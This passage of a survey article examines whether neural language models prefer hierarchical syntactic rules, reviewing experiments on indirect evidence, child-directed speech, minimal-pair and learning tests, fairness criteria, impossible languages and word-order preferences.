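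where $\hat{\theta}$ are the model's weights, $\hat{\theta}_{-i}$ the weights without the sentence, and $N$ the number of training sentences. The vector $g_i$ gives the direction in which the sentence pushes the weights, $q$ gives the direction that matters for the minimal pairs, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive result means that the model would do worse without the sentence. For large networks this is only an approximation, so Dai and colleagues checked it by retraining.

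They trained new models without the 60,000 most influential sentences that a filter for direct evidence misses, about 2.5% of the corpus. Accuracy fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The median extra drop was about 12 points. For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence to run the same test, removing 60,000 sentences of direct evidence lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect ones. This would explain why filtering out direct evidence often has so little effect.

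The influential sentences tend to share part of the structure being tested. For the pair "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves/itself", one influential sentence is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but no relative clause. Such partial matches were typically 4.7 times as common among the influential sentences as in the random group. The overlap in vocabulary was much smaller.

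Some of this evidence is hardly indirect. The filter for agreement between words like "those" and their nouns only covers nouns that appear in the test, so "those products" still counts as indirect evidence for "this sketch". Dai and colleagues didn't check a sample by hand for sentences that the filters missed. They also chose influential sentences using about a quarter of the BLiMP pairs and tested on the rest, but both sets come from the same templates. Accuracy fell most on phenomena the models had barely learned, where the removed sentences may have supported a habit specific to those templates rather than a rule.

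### Evidence from another language or from pictures

Indirect evidence can come from another language. In the cross-lingual experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, structural evidence in the first stage of training helped with English agreement in the second, but only slightly when the first stage wasn't in English.

With no shared vocabulary, the gain from English fell from 5.45 points to 0.79, from German from 1.68 to 0.77, and from Japanese from 0.53 to −0.26. With only 1,000 shared word pieces, the English gain rose to 5.76 and the German gain to 2.69. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a model can reuse a structural rule only if some shared words link the two languages. But in these runs they froze the transformer's layers before the second stage, so the model could adapt only its word embeddings. Without shared vocabulary, even the models that had trained on English evidence scored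 just 52%. They had barely learned English agreement in the second stage, so the test could hardly have detected a rule learned earlier.

Children also see what people are talking about. In a picture of a cat with glasses walking, the cat is obviously the one walking, which could help a learner connect "walks" with "cat". In *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?*, Kuribayashi and Baldwin (2023) trained captioning models on pictures with captions, most of which had a verb that agreed with both its subject and the nearest noun. For comparison, they trained the same models with random noise instead of pictures. They scored each model's preference for the hierarchical verb form using F1, where chance is 50.

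| Captions | Training steps | With pictures | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenes | 100 | 90.6 | 33.2 |
| Artificial scenes | 500 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Real photographs | 1,000 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Real photographs | 10,000 | 81.9 | 82.8 |

These scores are for one picture encoder, with 1% disambiguating captions in the training data. The artificial scenes are coloured shapes with captions like "two red rectangles with a black circle play soccer", and they show only what the caption mentions. These scenes made learning much faster, but the models trained without pictures soon caught up. Photographs made almost no difference, and the other nine pretrained encoders gave broadly similar results. Without any disambiguating captions, the models trained on photographs didn't come to prefer the hierarchical rule.

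Real captions are harder to match to what is in the photograph. For example, "Boys with eyes like that drive me crazy" accompanies a picture of one boy. Kuribayashi and Baldwin suggest that a learner needs help finding the relevant part of a scene, such as by following a parent's gaze, and they treat the artificial scenes as a stand-in for such help. That's a large assumption, since gaze doesn't remove everything else from view. Sight can't be essential anyway, because blind children learn language too, as Yang and colleagues point out.

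### Does child-directed text help?

In 2021, Philip Huebner and colleagues reported that a small model trained on 5 million words of child-directed speech from CHILDES was about as good at grammar as a RoBERTa trained on 30 billion words. Mueller and Linzen later found that pretraining on speech to children favours hierarchical rules. Others have found no benefit. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained models on 29 million words of child-directed speech and concluded that it isn't uniquely valuable. They suspect that children learn more efficiently than these models.

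Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, compared training on CHILDES with training on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in English, French and German. In English, the better corpus depended on the test. GPT-2-style models scored 61% on BLiMP with either corpus. On Zorro, a set of minimal pairs that Huebner and colleagues made with words common in children's input, they scored 76% with CHILDES and 69% with Wikipedia. On CLAMS, which tests only subject-verb agreement, they scored 60% with CHILDES and 71% with Wikipedia.

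Part of the Zorro advantage came from pairs that involve questions, and questions make up 40% of the English CHILDES data. Word frequency is another problem. One CLAMS sentence contains the word "author", which occurs 673 times in the Wikipedia sample and twice in CHILDES. Padovani and colleagues therefore built new agreement pairs using only words that occur in both corpora. In one set, the nouns and verbs are spread across the frequency range of CHILDES, and in the other, across that of Wikipedia.

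| Trained on | Test words chosen from | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | CHILDES | 63% | 78% | 73% |
| CHILDES | Wikipedia | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Wikipedia | CHILDES | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 75% | 88% | 82% |

Models trained on Wikipedia did better than models trained on CHILDES in all three languages, even on words chosen to suit CHILDES. Padovani and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise phrases from repetitive text but has to form general rules when the text is varied. Their evidence for this is weak. Models whose answers depended less on word frequency tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only −0.34 and not statistically significant.

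Yang and colleagues report the opposite overall result, with models trained on their child-oriented text beating those trained on Wikipedia. They note that their corpus includes more than speech to children and that they tested different phenomena. But the advantage comes largely from "wanna". On questions, transformers trained on Wikipedia did better at every corpus size, by 60.4% to 51.9% at 100M words. Children hear plenty of questions, but few like those in the test, which have a relative clause inside the subject. Mueller and Linzen's models got the remaining evidence they needed from fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, many of which were statements with such clauses. Speech to children may make the hierarchical rule easier to learn from those examples, even if it doesn't contain enough evidence to teach the rule on its own.

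Most of these comparisons also change two things at once, because CHILDES is both spoken and addressed to children, while Wikipedia is neither. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, added speech between adults to the comparison. They disrupted the syntax of each training corpus and measured how well models still learned the meanings of verbs. Every model got worse, but those trained on speech, whether to children or adults, declined less than those trained on writing. Nobody has yet made the same comparison for question formation.

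## Do the tests measure a preference for structure?

Most of the tests described so far compare a network's answers with two rules, one hierarchical and one linear. Critics have questioned whether answers that match the hierarchical rule show that the network prefers structure. Their objections cover nearly every step of that inference, from the choice of rules to what the results imply about children.

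### Rules that nobody named

The two rules a test compares are never the only ones that fit the training data. For example, if a network learns to answer "b" to "aabaa" and "a" to "bbabb", at least three rules could explain its answers.

| Rule | aabaa | aaabaaa | abaaaaa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the middle symbol | b | b | a |
| Give the third symbol | b | a | a |
| Give the rarer symbol | b | b | b |

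The middle-symbol rule is the hierarchical one, because it treats the string as matching pairs nested around a centre. An experimenter who considers only the first two rules and tests on "aaabaaa" will count "b" as a hierarchical answer, but a network that picks the rarer symbol will also answer "b".

Michael Wilson and Robert Frank raised this problem in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2023). An earlier experiment on artificial tasks had found that transformers and LSTMs prefer a hierarchical rule to a linear one. Wilson and Frank considered a wider range of rules and found that transformers preferred one based on counting.

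With real English, the unnamed rule may be about pairs of neighbouring words. In 2005, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen trained a simple word-pair model on 10,705 utterances addressed to one-year-olds, none of which was a question with a relative clause in the subject. The model still chose "Is the lady who is there eating?" over "Is the lady who there is eating?", and got 96% of such pairs right. In *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus* (2008), Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues repeated the experiment, got 87%, and worked out why the model succeeded.

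The model estimates the probability of a word $w_i$ after the word $w_{i-1}$ as

$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-1}) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{c(w_{i-1}w_i)}{c(w_{i-1})} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{c(w_i)}{N}$$

where $c$ counts occurrences in the training text and $N$ is the number of words in it. If a pair never occurs, only the second term is left, which depends on how common the second word is.

The question "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" contains the word pairs "who is", "is crying" and "crying hurt". Its ungrammatical partner, "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?", instead contains "who crying", "crying is" and "is hurt". Only "who is" occurs in the training text, so "is crying" and "who crying" get the same probability and cancel out, as do "crying hurt" and "is hurt". The comparison then depends on "who is" and "crying is", and "who is" is about 19 times as probable. Every correct question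 in the test contains either "who is" or "that is", and Kam and colleagues traced 80 of the model's 87 successes to these two pairs.

All 12 cases of "who is" came from questions like "Who is in there?", and all 23 cases of "that is" came from sentences like "That is a rose", so none came from relative clauses. Kam and colleagues then changed the test in ways that kept the hierarchical rule the same but removed the help these pairs gave.

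| Test | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Relative "who" and "that" given their own labels | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| Relative "who" and "that" replaced by "the" | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Object relatives ("Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?") | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Questions with "does" ("Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?") | 49% | 51% | 0% |
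| Dutch questions | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

McCoy and colleagues cite this work as a reason for testing tense reinflection as well as question formation, since a single rule based on word sequences is unlikely to look hierarchical on both tasks. A network could still pass both by using a different surface rule for each.

The question data don't seem to contain a word pair like "who is" that would favour the hierarchical rule, at least for simple sentences. For "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule's output contains "who sing", which never occurs in training because every verb in a statement has an auxiliary. But the hierarchical rule's output contains "sing move", which never occurs in training either, so avoiding unfamiliar word pairs wouldn't obviously lead a network to one output over the other.

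Another partial answer is to score complete outputs against both rules, as DuSell and Cotterell did, which shows when a network follows neither. A classification task like MSGS can't do this because it allows only two answers. A high hierarchical score is good evidence against the linear rule used in the test, but it becomes evidence for a preference for structure only as experimenters rule out other explanations.

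### Hidden cues and faulty data

Ambiguous training data are ambiguous only about the rule being tested, and the question data contain other cues that English has phrases, such as agreement. McCoy and colleagues point out that phrases such as "by the yaks" are also a cue, because they appear after both subjects and objects. A learner that assumes different parts of the language work alike could conclude from such cues that English is hierarchical in general and apply this to questions.

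Children's input contains both cues, so it would be odd to call them a defect in an experiment about learning language, but they do change what the experiment measures. Yedetore and Kim's language models mostly lost their hierarchical preference when agreement was removed, so that preference depends on the training data as well as on the transformer and its training objective.

Faults in the test data are more serious. DuSell and Cotterell found several in the German passive data that Mueller and colleagues had used to test pretrained models. The linear rule for this data is to move the second noun phrase to the front. In training, that phrase is always a direct object in the accusative case ("den Löwen", the lion). In the generalisation set, it follows a preposition and is in the dative ("dem Löwen"). A network that learned to move accusative phrases would skip the dative phrase and move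 the direct object, without learning anything about nesting.

Some German forms are also ambiguous. "Den Löwen" can be one lion in the accusative or several in the dative, so a sentence can have two correct passives, but the dataset accepts only one. Some target outputs also contained mistakes, such as "der Löwen" where German requires "der Löwe". DuSell and Cotterell corrected these mistakes, but the problem with case remained, and even their ordinary transformer strongly preferred the hierarchical rule.

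This may also be why Mueller and colleagues' LSTM without pretraining did much better on German passives than on English ones. The near-perfect German passive scores of mT5 and mBART are therefore weak evidence of a preference for structure. The tests on English passives and German questions don't have this fault, so the main finding about pretraining still holds. The English passive data have a smaller flaw, which is that the second noun and the object are sometimes the same word, so moving either one counts as correct under both rules.

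### Learning tests and minimal pairs

Fine-tuning on thousands of sentences from a few templates is very different from how people normally use a model, so the result may be weak evidence of how the model processes ordinary English. Minimal-pair tests avoid this problem because they need no extra training.

The argument for learning tests is that the experimenter controls the evidence about the task. This is true even for a pretrained model if the labels are arbitrary, as they are in MSGS. A minimal pair shows which sentence a model prefers, but not how it came to prefer it, because its pretraining text may have contained many sentences like the correct one.

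Minimal pairs are also easier to pass by accident. A model that used only neighbouring words got 87% of the questions right in the minimal pairs that Kam and colleagues studied. Models trained on many languages raise another difficulty. According to *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), such a model may give a sentence a fairly high probability because a similar pattern is acceptable in another language from its training data.

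Incidental features of a learning test can affect its results, and even the format of the answer can matter a great deal. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, discuss COGS, a dataset of generated sentences that a network has to translate into logical formulas. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had raised accuracy on one of its tests from 0% to 20.5% just by adding filler words like "um" and changing the word order of some sentences. Moisio and colleagues also note that datasets meant to measure the same ability rank models in different orders.

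The learning test measures which property a model picks up when a new task leaves the choice open. This is useful to know because fine-tuning data often leave such choices open too. But the objection is right about one common reading of the results: a poor score on MSGS doesn't mean that a model ignores structure when it reads or writes. RoBERTa-base, for example, did very well on minimal pairs for auxiliary fronting.

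Filtered-corpus tests have some of the advantages of each method, because the experimenter controls the evidence without fine-tuning the model. But accidental cues in the test sentences could still distort the results.

### Is it fair to withhold the evidence?

If a network has never seen a question with a relative clause in the subject, perhaps nobody should expect it to form one correctly. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, turned this worry into a formal criterion. They imagine a baseline learner that is essentially a lookup table. It is given the correct tree for each training example, with the correct label at every node, and memorises what each operation returns for each input. A training set is fair if this learner would get every test example right.

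Their simplest example uses statements of the form "if X, then Y". X is true (T) or false (F), and Y is the result of applying "not" or "same" to T or F. "Not" reverses the value and "same" leaves it unchanged. There are eight such statements, but four are enough for training.

| Training statement | What "if ... then" receives | What the inner operation receives |
|---|---|---|
| If T, then same(F) | T, F | "Same" receives F |
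| If T, then not(F) | T, T | "Not" receives F |
| If F, then not(T) | F, F | "Not" receives T |
| If F, then same(T) | F, T | "Same" receives T |

The data now covers all four combinations of truth values for "if ... then", and both T and F for each of the two inner operations. The lookup table can therefore be used to evaluate "if T, then not(T)", although that statement is new. If one of these cases were missing, the data wouldn't determine the operation's output for it, and we couldn't infer anything about the learner from a wrong answer.

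Geiger and colleagues applied the criterion to a task in which a network had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contained words like "every", "no" and "not". Standard networks did badly even though the data were provably sufficient. Only networks designed for the task did well, and they still made mistakes.

Whether question formation passes depends on how the experimenter labels phrases. The network has already seen questions with the same kind of subject if "my walrus" and "my walrus who doesn't sing" are both labelled singular noun phrases, but not if they are labelled as different types. The lookup table is given these labels, whereas a network trained on strings has to learn that both are noun phrases, which is a large part of what the hierarchical rule requires.

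Moisio and colleagues think the criterion is too strict. They observe that Geiger and colleagues define a property that is sufficient for fairness but then treat it as necessary. They also compare the network to human readers, who can understand a sentence whose subject is a long structure they have never seen in that position. This comparison is less convincing, because an adult reader has had years of English and the network has only a small artificial dataset.

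Moisio and colleagues' experiment is a better reply. In COGS, phrases like "on the plate" occur only inside objects during training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), and the test puts them inside subjects ("The pizza in the oven burned"). This test is unfair by Geiger and colleagues' criterion. Moisio and colleagues kept subjects containing such phrases out of the training data and added other kinds of noun phrase to it, one after another. The table shows average accuracy over 12 random seeds.

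| Added to the training data (cumulative) | Accuracy on the withheld structure |
|---|---|
| Nothing but more sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "eating a bone" in subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plural nouns | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The largest gains came from changes that made noun phrases more varied. Adding more sentences of the existing kinds didn't help, and adding tenses, which introduces no new kinds of noun phrase, made a difference well within the variation between seeds. When many kinds of phrase appear as both subjects and objects, the network probably learns that any phrase that can be an object can also be a subject. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that networks settle on a general rule only when their training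 sentences are varied enough.

Variety isn't always enough, though. On a harder dataset called SLOG, a similar set of additions raised accuracy on subjects with relative clauses, the structure withheld in question formation, from 0% to only 1.8%. The results show that a transformer can succeed at a task that is unfair by the criterion, so the criterion can't mark the limit of what is learnable, but they don't show that a transformer can learn every withheld structure.

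The dispute over fairness matters less for tests of preference than for tests of ability. Preference tests deliberately use ambiguous training data, which can't settle which rule is correct. A network that fronts the first auxiliary has followed a linear rule that fits those data perfectly. Fairness becomes essential if someone treats that answer as a lack of ability. To test ability, the experimenter has to supply the missing evidence, as the MSGS control tasks do.

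### Success, failure and innate knowledge

Nativists accept the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which assumes that no general-purpose learner could learn the right rule from a child's input. Empiricists, as Yang and colleagues describe them, think indirect evidence is enough for a learner that tracks patterns in what it hears and works out what speakers mean.

A network with no built-in grammar that learned the rule from a child's input would refute the assumption. It would show that children could learn the rule without an inborn bias, but not that they have none or that they learn the same way as the network. We can conclude less from a network's failure, since children have so much that it lacks.

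Hardly anyone now has to choose between a full innate grammar and no bias at all. In the 1990s book *Rethinking Innateness*, Jeffrey Elman and colleagues argued that inborn biases lie in how the brain is wired, because genes are unlikely to spell out rules. McCoy and colleagues see partial support for this in their finding that small details of a network mattered a lot, though only their tree network consistently generalised hierarchically. They suggest that children might be born with a tendency to work out phrases from intonation or meaning, and might already know the basic phrases of their language when they start learning questions. They also think people may be more inclined than networks to treat different constructions alike, which would let people learn more from indirect evidence.

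Kam and colleagues suggest another compromise. Children could begin with statistics about words and later switch to grammatical rules, perhaps with some innate guidance. A child who never made the switch would make glaring errors wherever the statistics are misleading, as they were for the Dutch questions.

DuSell and Cotterell note that a preference is always partly a property of the learner, because for any training set someone could devise a learner that ignores every hint in it. They think the useful question is whether a reasonably simple learner, not designed for the task, can arrive at the hierarchical rule. The stack in their transformer contains no English grammar, but it does bias the model towards hierarchical structure.

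By this standard, the strongest nativist claim, that learning syntax requires innate syntax, looks doubtful as a general principle. But it hasn't been refuted for its most famous example, the rule for forming questions. Networks trained only on natural text, in amounts comparable to a child's language input, haven't learned the hierarchical version of that rule, either in Yedetore and colleagues' experiments or in POSH-BENCH.

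### Impossible languages

A different argument about innateness concerns languages that no human community speaks, such as one in which negation depends on counting words. *Large languages, impossible languages and human brains* (Moro et al., 2023) argues that the distinction between possible and impossible languages is biological, because people process the two kinds in different brain regions. By this argument, if language models learn both kinds equally well, they can't tell us much about human language.

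Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words, for example, and others put a marker for the verb's number a fixed distance after the verb. The models learned English more easily than the altered versions, which suggests that how easily transformers learn a language depends more on its structure than the critics had claimed.

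The replies dispute this on several grounds. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the difficult languages were just more complex or more random than English. It also argues that models learned some impossible languages easily, which counts against them as models of human language. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the comparison to more languages and found no stable boundary between real languages and altered ones. Models learned each real language about as easily as its altered versions, and often did better on the altered ones.

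*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) also found an advantage for natural language. A small GPT-2 reached a final loss of 0.83 on natural text, 1.63 on a version with a parity (odd-or-even) rule for negation, and 1.81 on reversed text. Each condition had only one training run. If the losses are in the usual units, a loss of 0.83 is equivalent to choosing between about 2.3 equally likely tokens at each step. Ordinary English is much less predictable, so the text was probably very repetitive or the model had memorised it.

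Randomness can't explain difficulty with reversed text. The probability of a sentence can be broken down from either end:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}) = \log P(w_1, \ldots, w_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_{i+1}, \ldots, w_n)$$

A perfect predictor would therefore have the same total loss in both directions, so if a network does worse on reversed text, that direction must be harder for the network to learn. Shuffling would raise even a perfect predictor's loss, because a random order adds information that nobody could predict.

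A reversed sentence has the same phrases as the original, in mirror image, so a model's trouble with reversed English can't be a sign that it prefers rules about phrases. Hunter (2025) makes the broader point in the title of his reply, *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (a constituent is a phrase). To test for a structural preference, an experimenter would need two equally complex and equally unfamiliar languages, one with a rule about phrases and one with a rule about positions. Tests of question formation come closer to this than most work on impossible languages, because the two rules they compare both move an auxiliary and differ only in how it is located.

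### Word orders that models never saw

People also have preferences about the order of words before a noun, and these are a useful test because they appear even when learners get no evidence about the order. In the English phrase "these two fluffy dogs", "fluffy" describes the dogs, "two" counts the fluffy dogs, and "these" picks out that group, so the words closest to the noun combine with it first in meaning. In experiments with invented languages, people learn phrases with only one such word at a time. When they later have to combine two, they tend to choose an order that mirrors the meaning in this way.

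Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, imitated this with language models. They took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and rewrote every noun phrase that had more than one demonstrative, numeral or group of adjectives, so that only one was left in each version. They then trained models of three sizes, with five random seeds each, and compared the two possible orders of modifiers $M_1$ and $M_2$ before a noun $N$ in a context $c$:

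$$\text{HC}\Delta = \log P(M_1 M_2 N \mid c) - \log P(M_2 M_1 N \mid c)$$

A positive value means that the model prefers the human-like order.

| Model size (parameters) | Average HCΔ | Human-like order, all 150 pairs | Human-like order, demonstrative and numeral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 million | 1.12 | 76.0% | 94% |
| 110 million | 1.11 | 73.3% | 94% |
| 350 million | 0.87 | 70.0% | 80% |

An HCΔ of 1.1 means that the human-like order is about three times as probable as the other. Word association is one possible reason for this preference, but the associations in the training text didn't predict the models' preferences. In that text, adjectives are the most closely tied to particular nouns, followed by numerals and then demonstratives, so a learner might put the most closely associated word next to the noun.

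The models also differed from people, whose preference is typically strongest for a demonstrative with an adjective ("these fluffy dogs"). The models' preference was weakest for that combination and strongest for a demonstrative with a numeral ("these two dogs").

Some evidence about word order probably survived the rewriting. The rewriting didn't target articles, so phrases like "the two dogs" and "the fluffy dogs" should have remained. A model that had learned to treat "these" like "the" could put "these" first without having learned how the meanings combine. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld looked for phrases like "those two" used without a noun, which would also show the order, and found none. That is surprising in 100 million tokens, and the parser may have labelled such phrases differently.

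The experiment therefore shows that a general learner can arrive at a human-like order without direct examples, though perhaps by analogy with articles. People in the invented-language experiments also already had a native language, but some preferred the order that mirrors meaning even when their native language gave conflicting evidence. Training models on a language that gives such conflicting evidence would be a much harder test.
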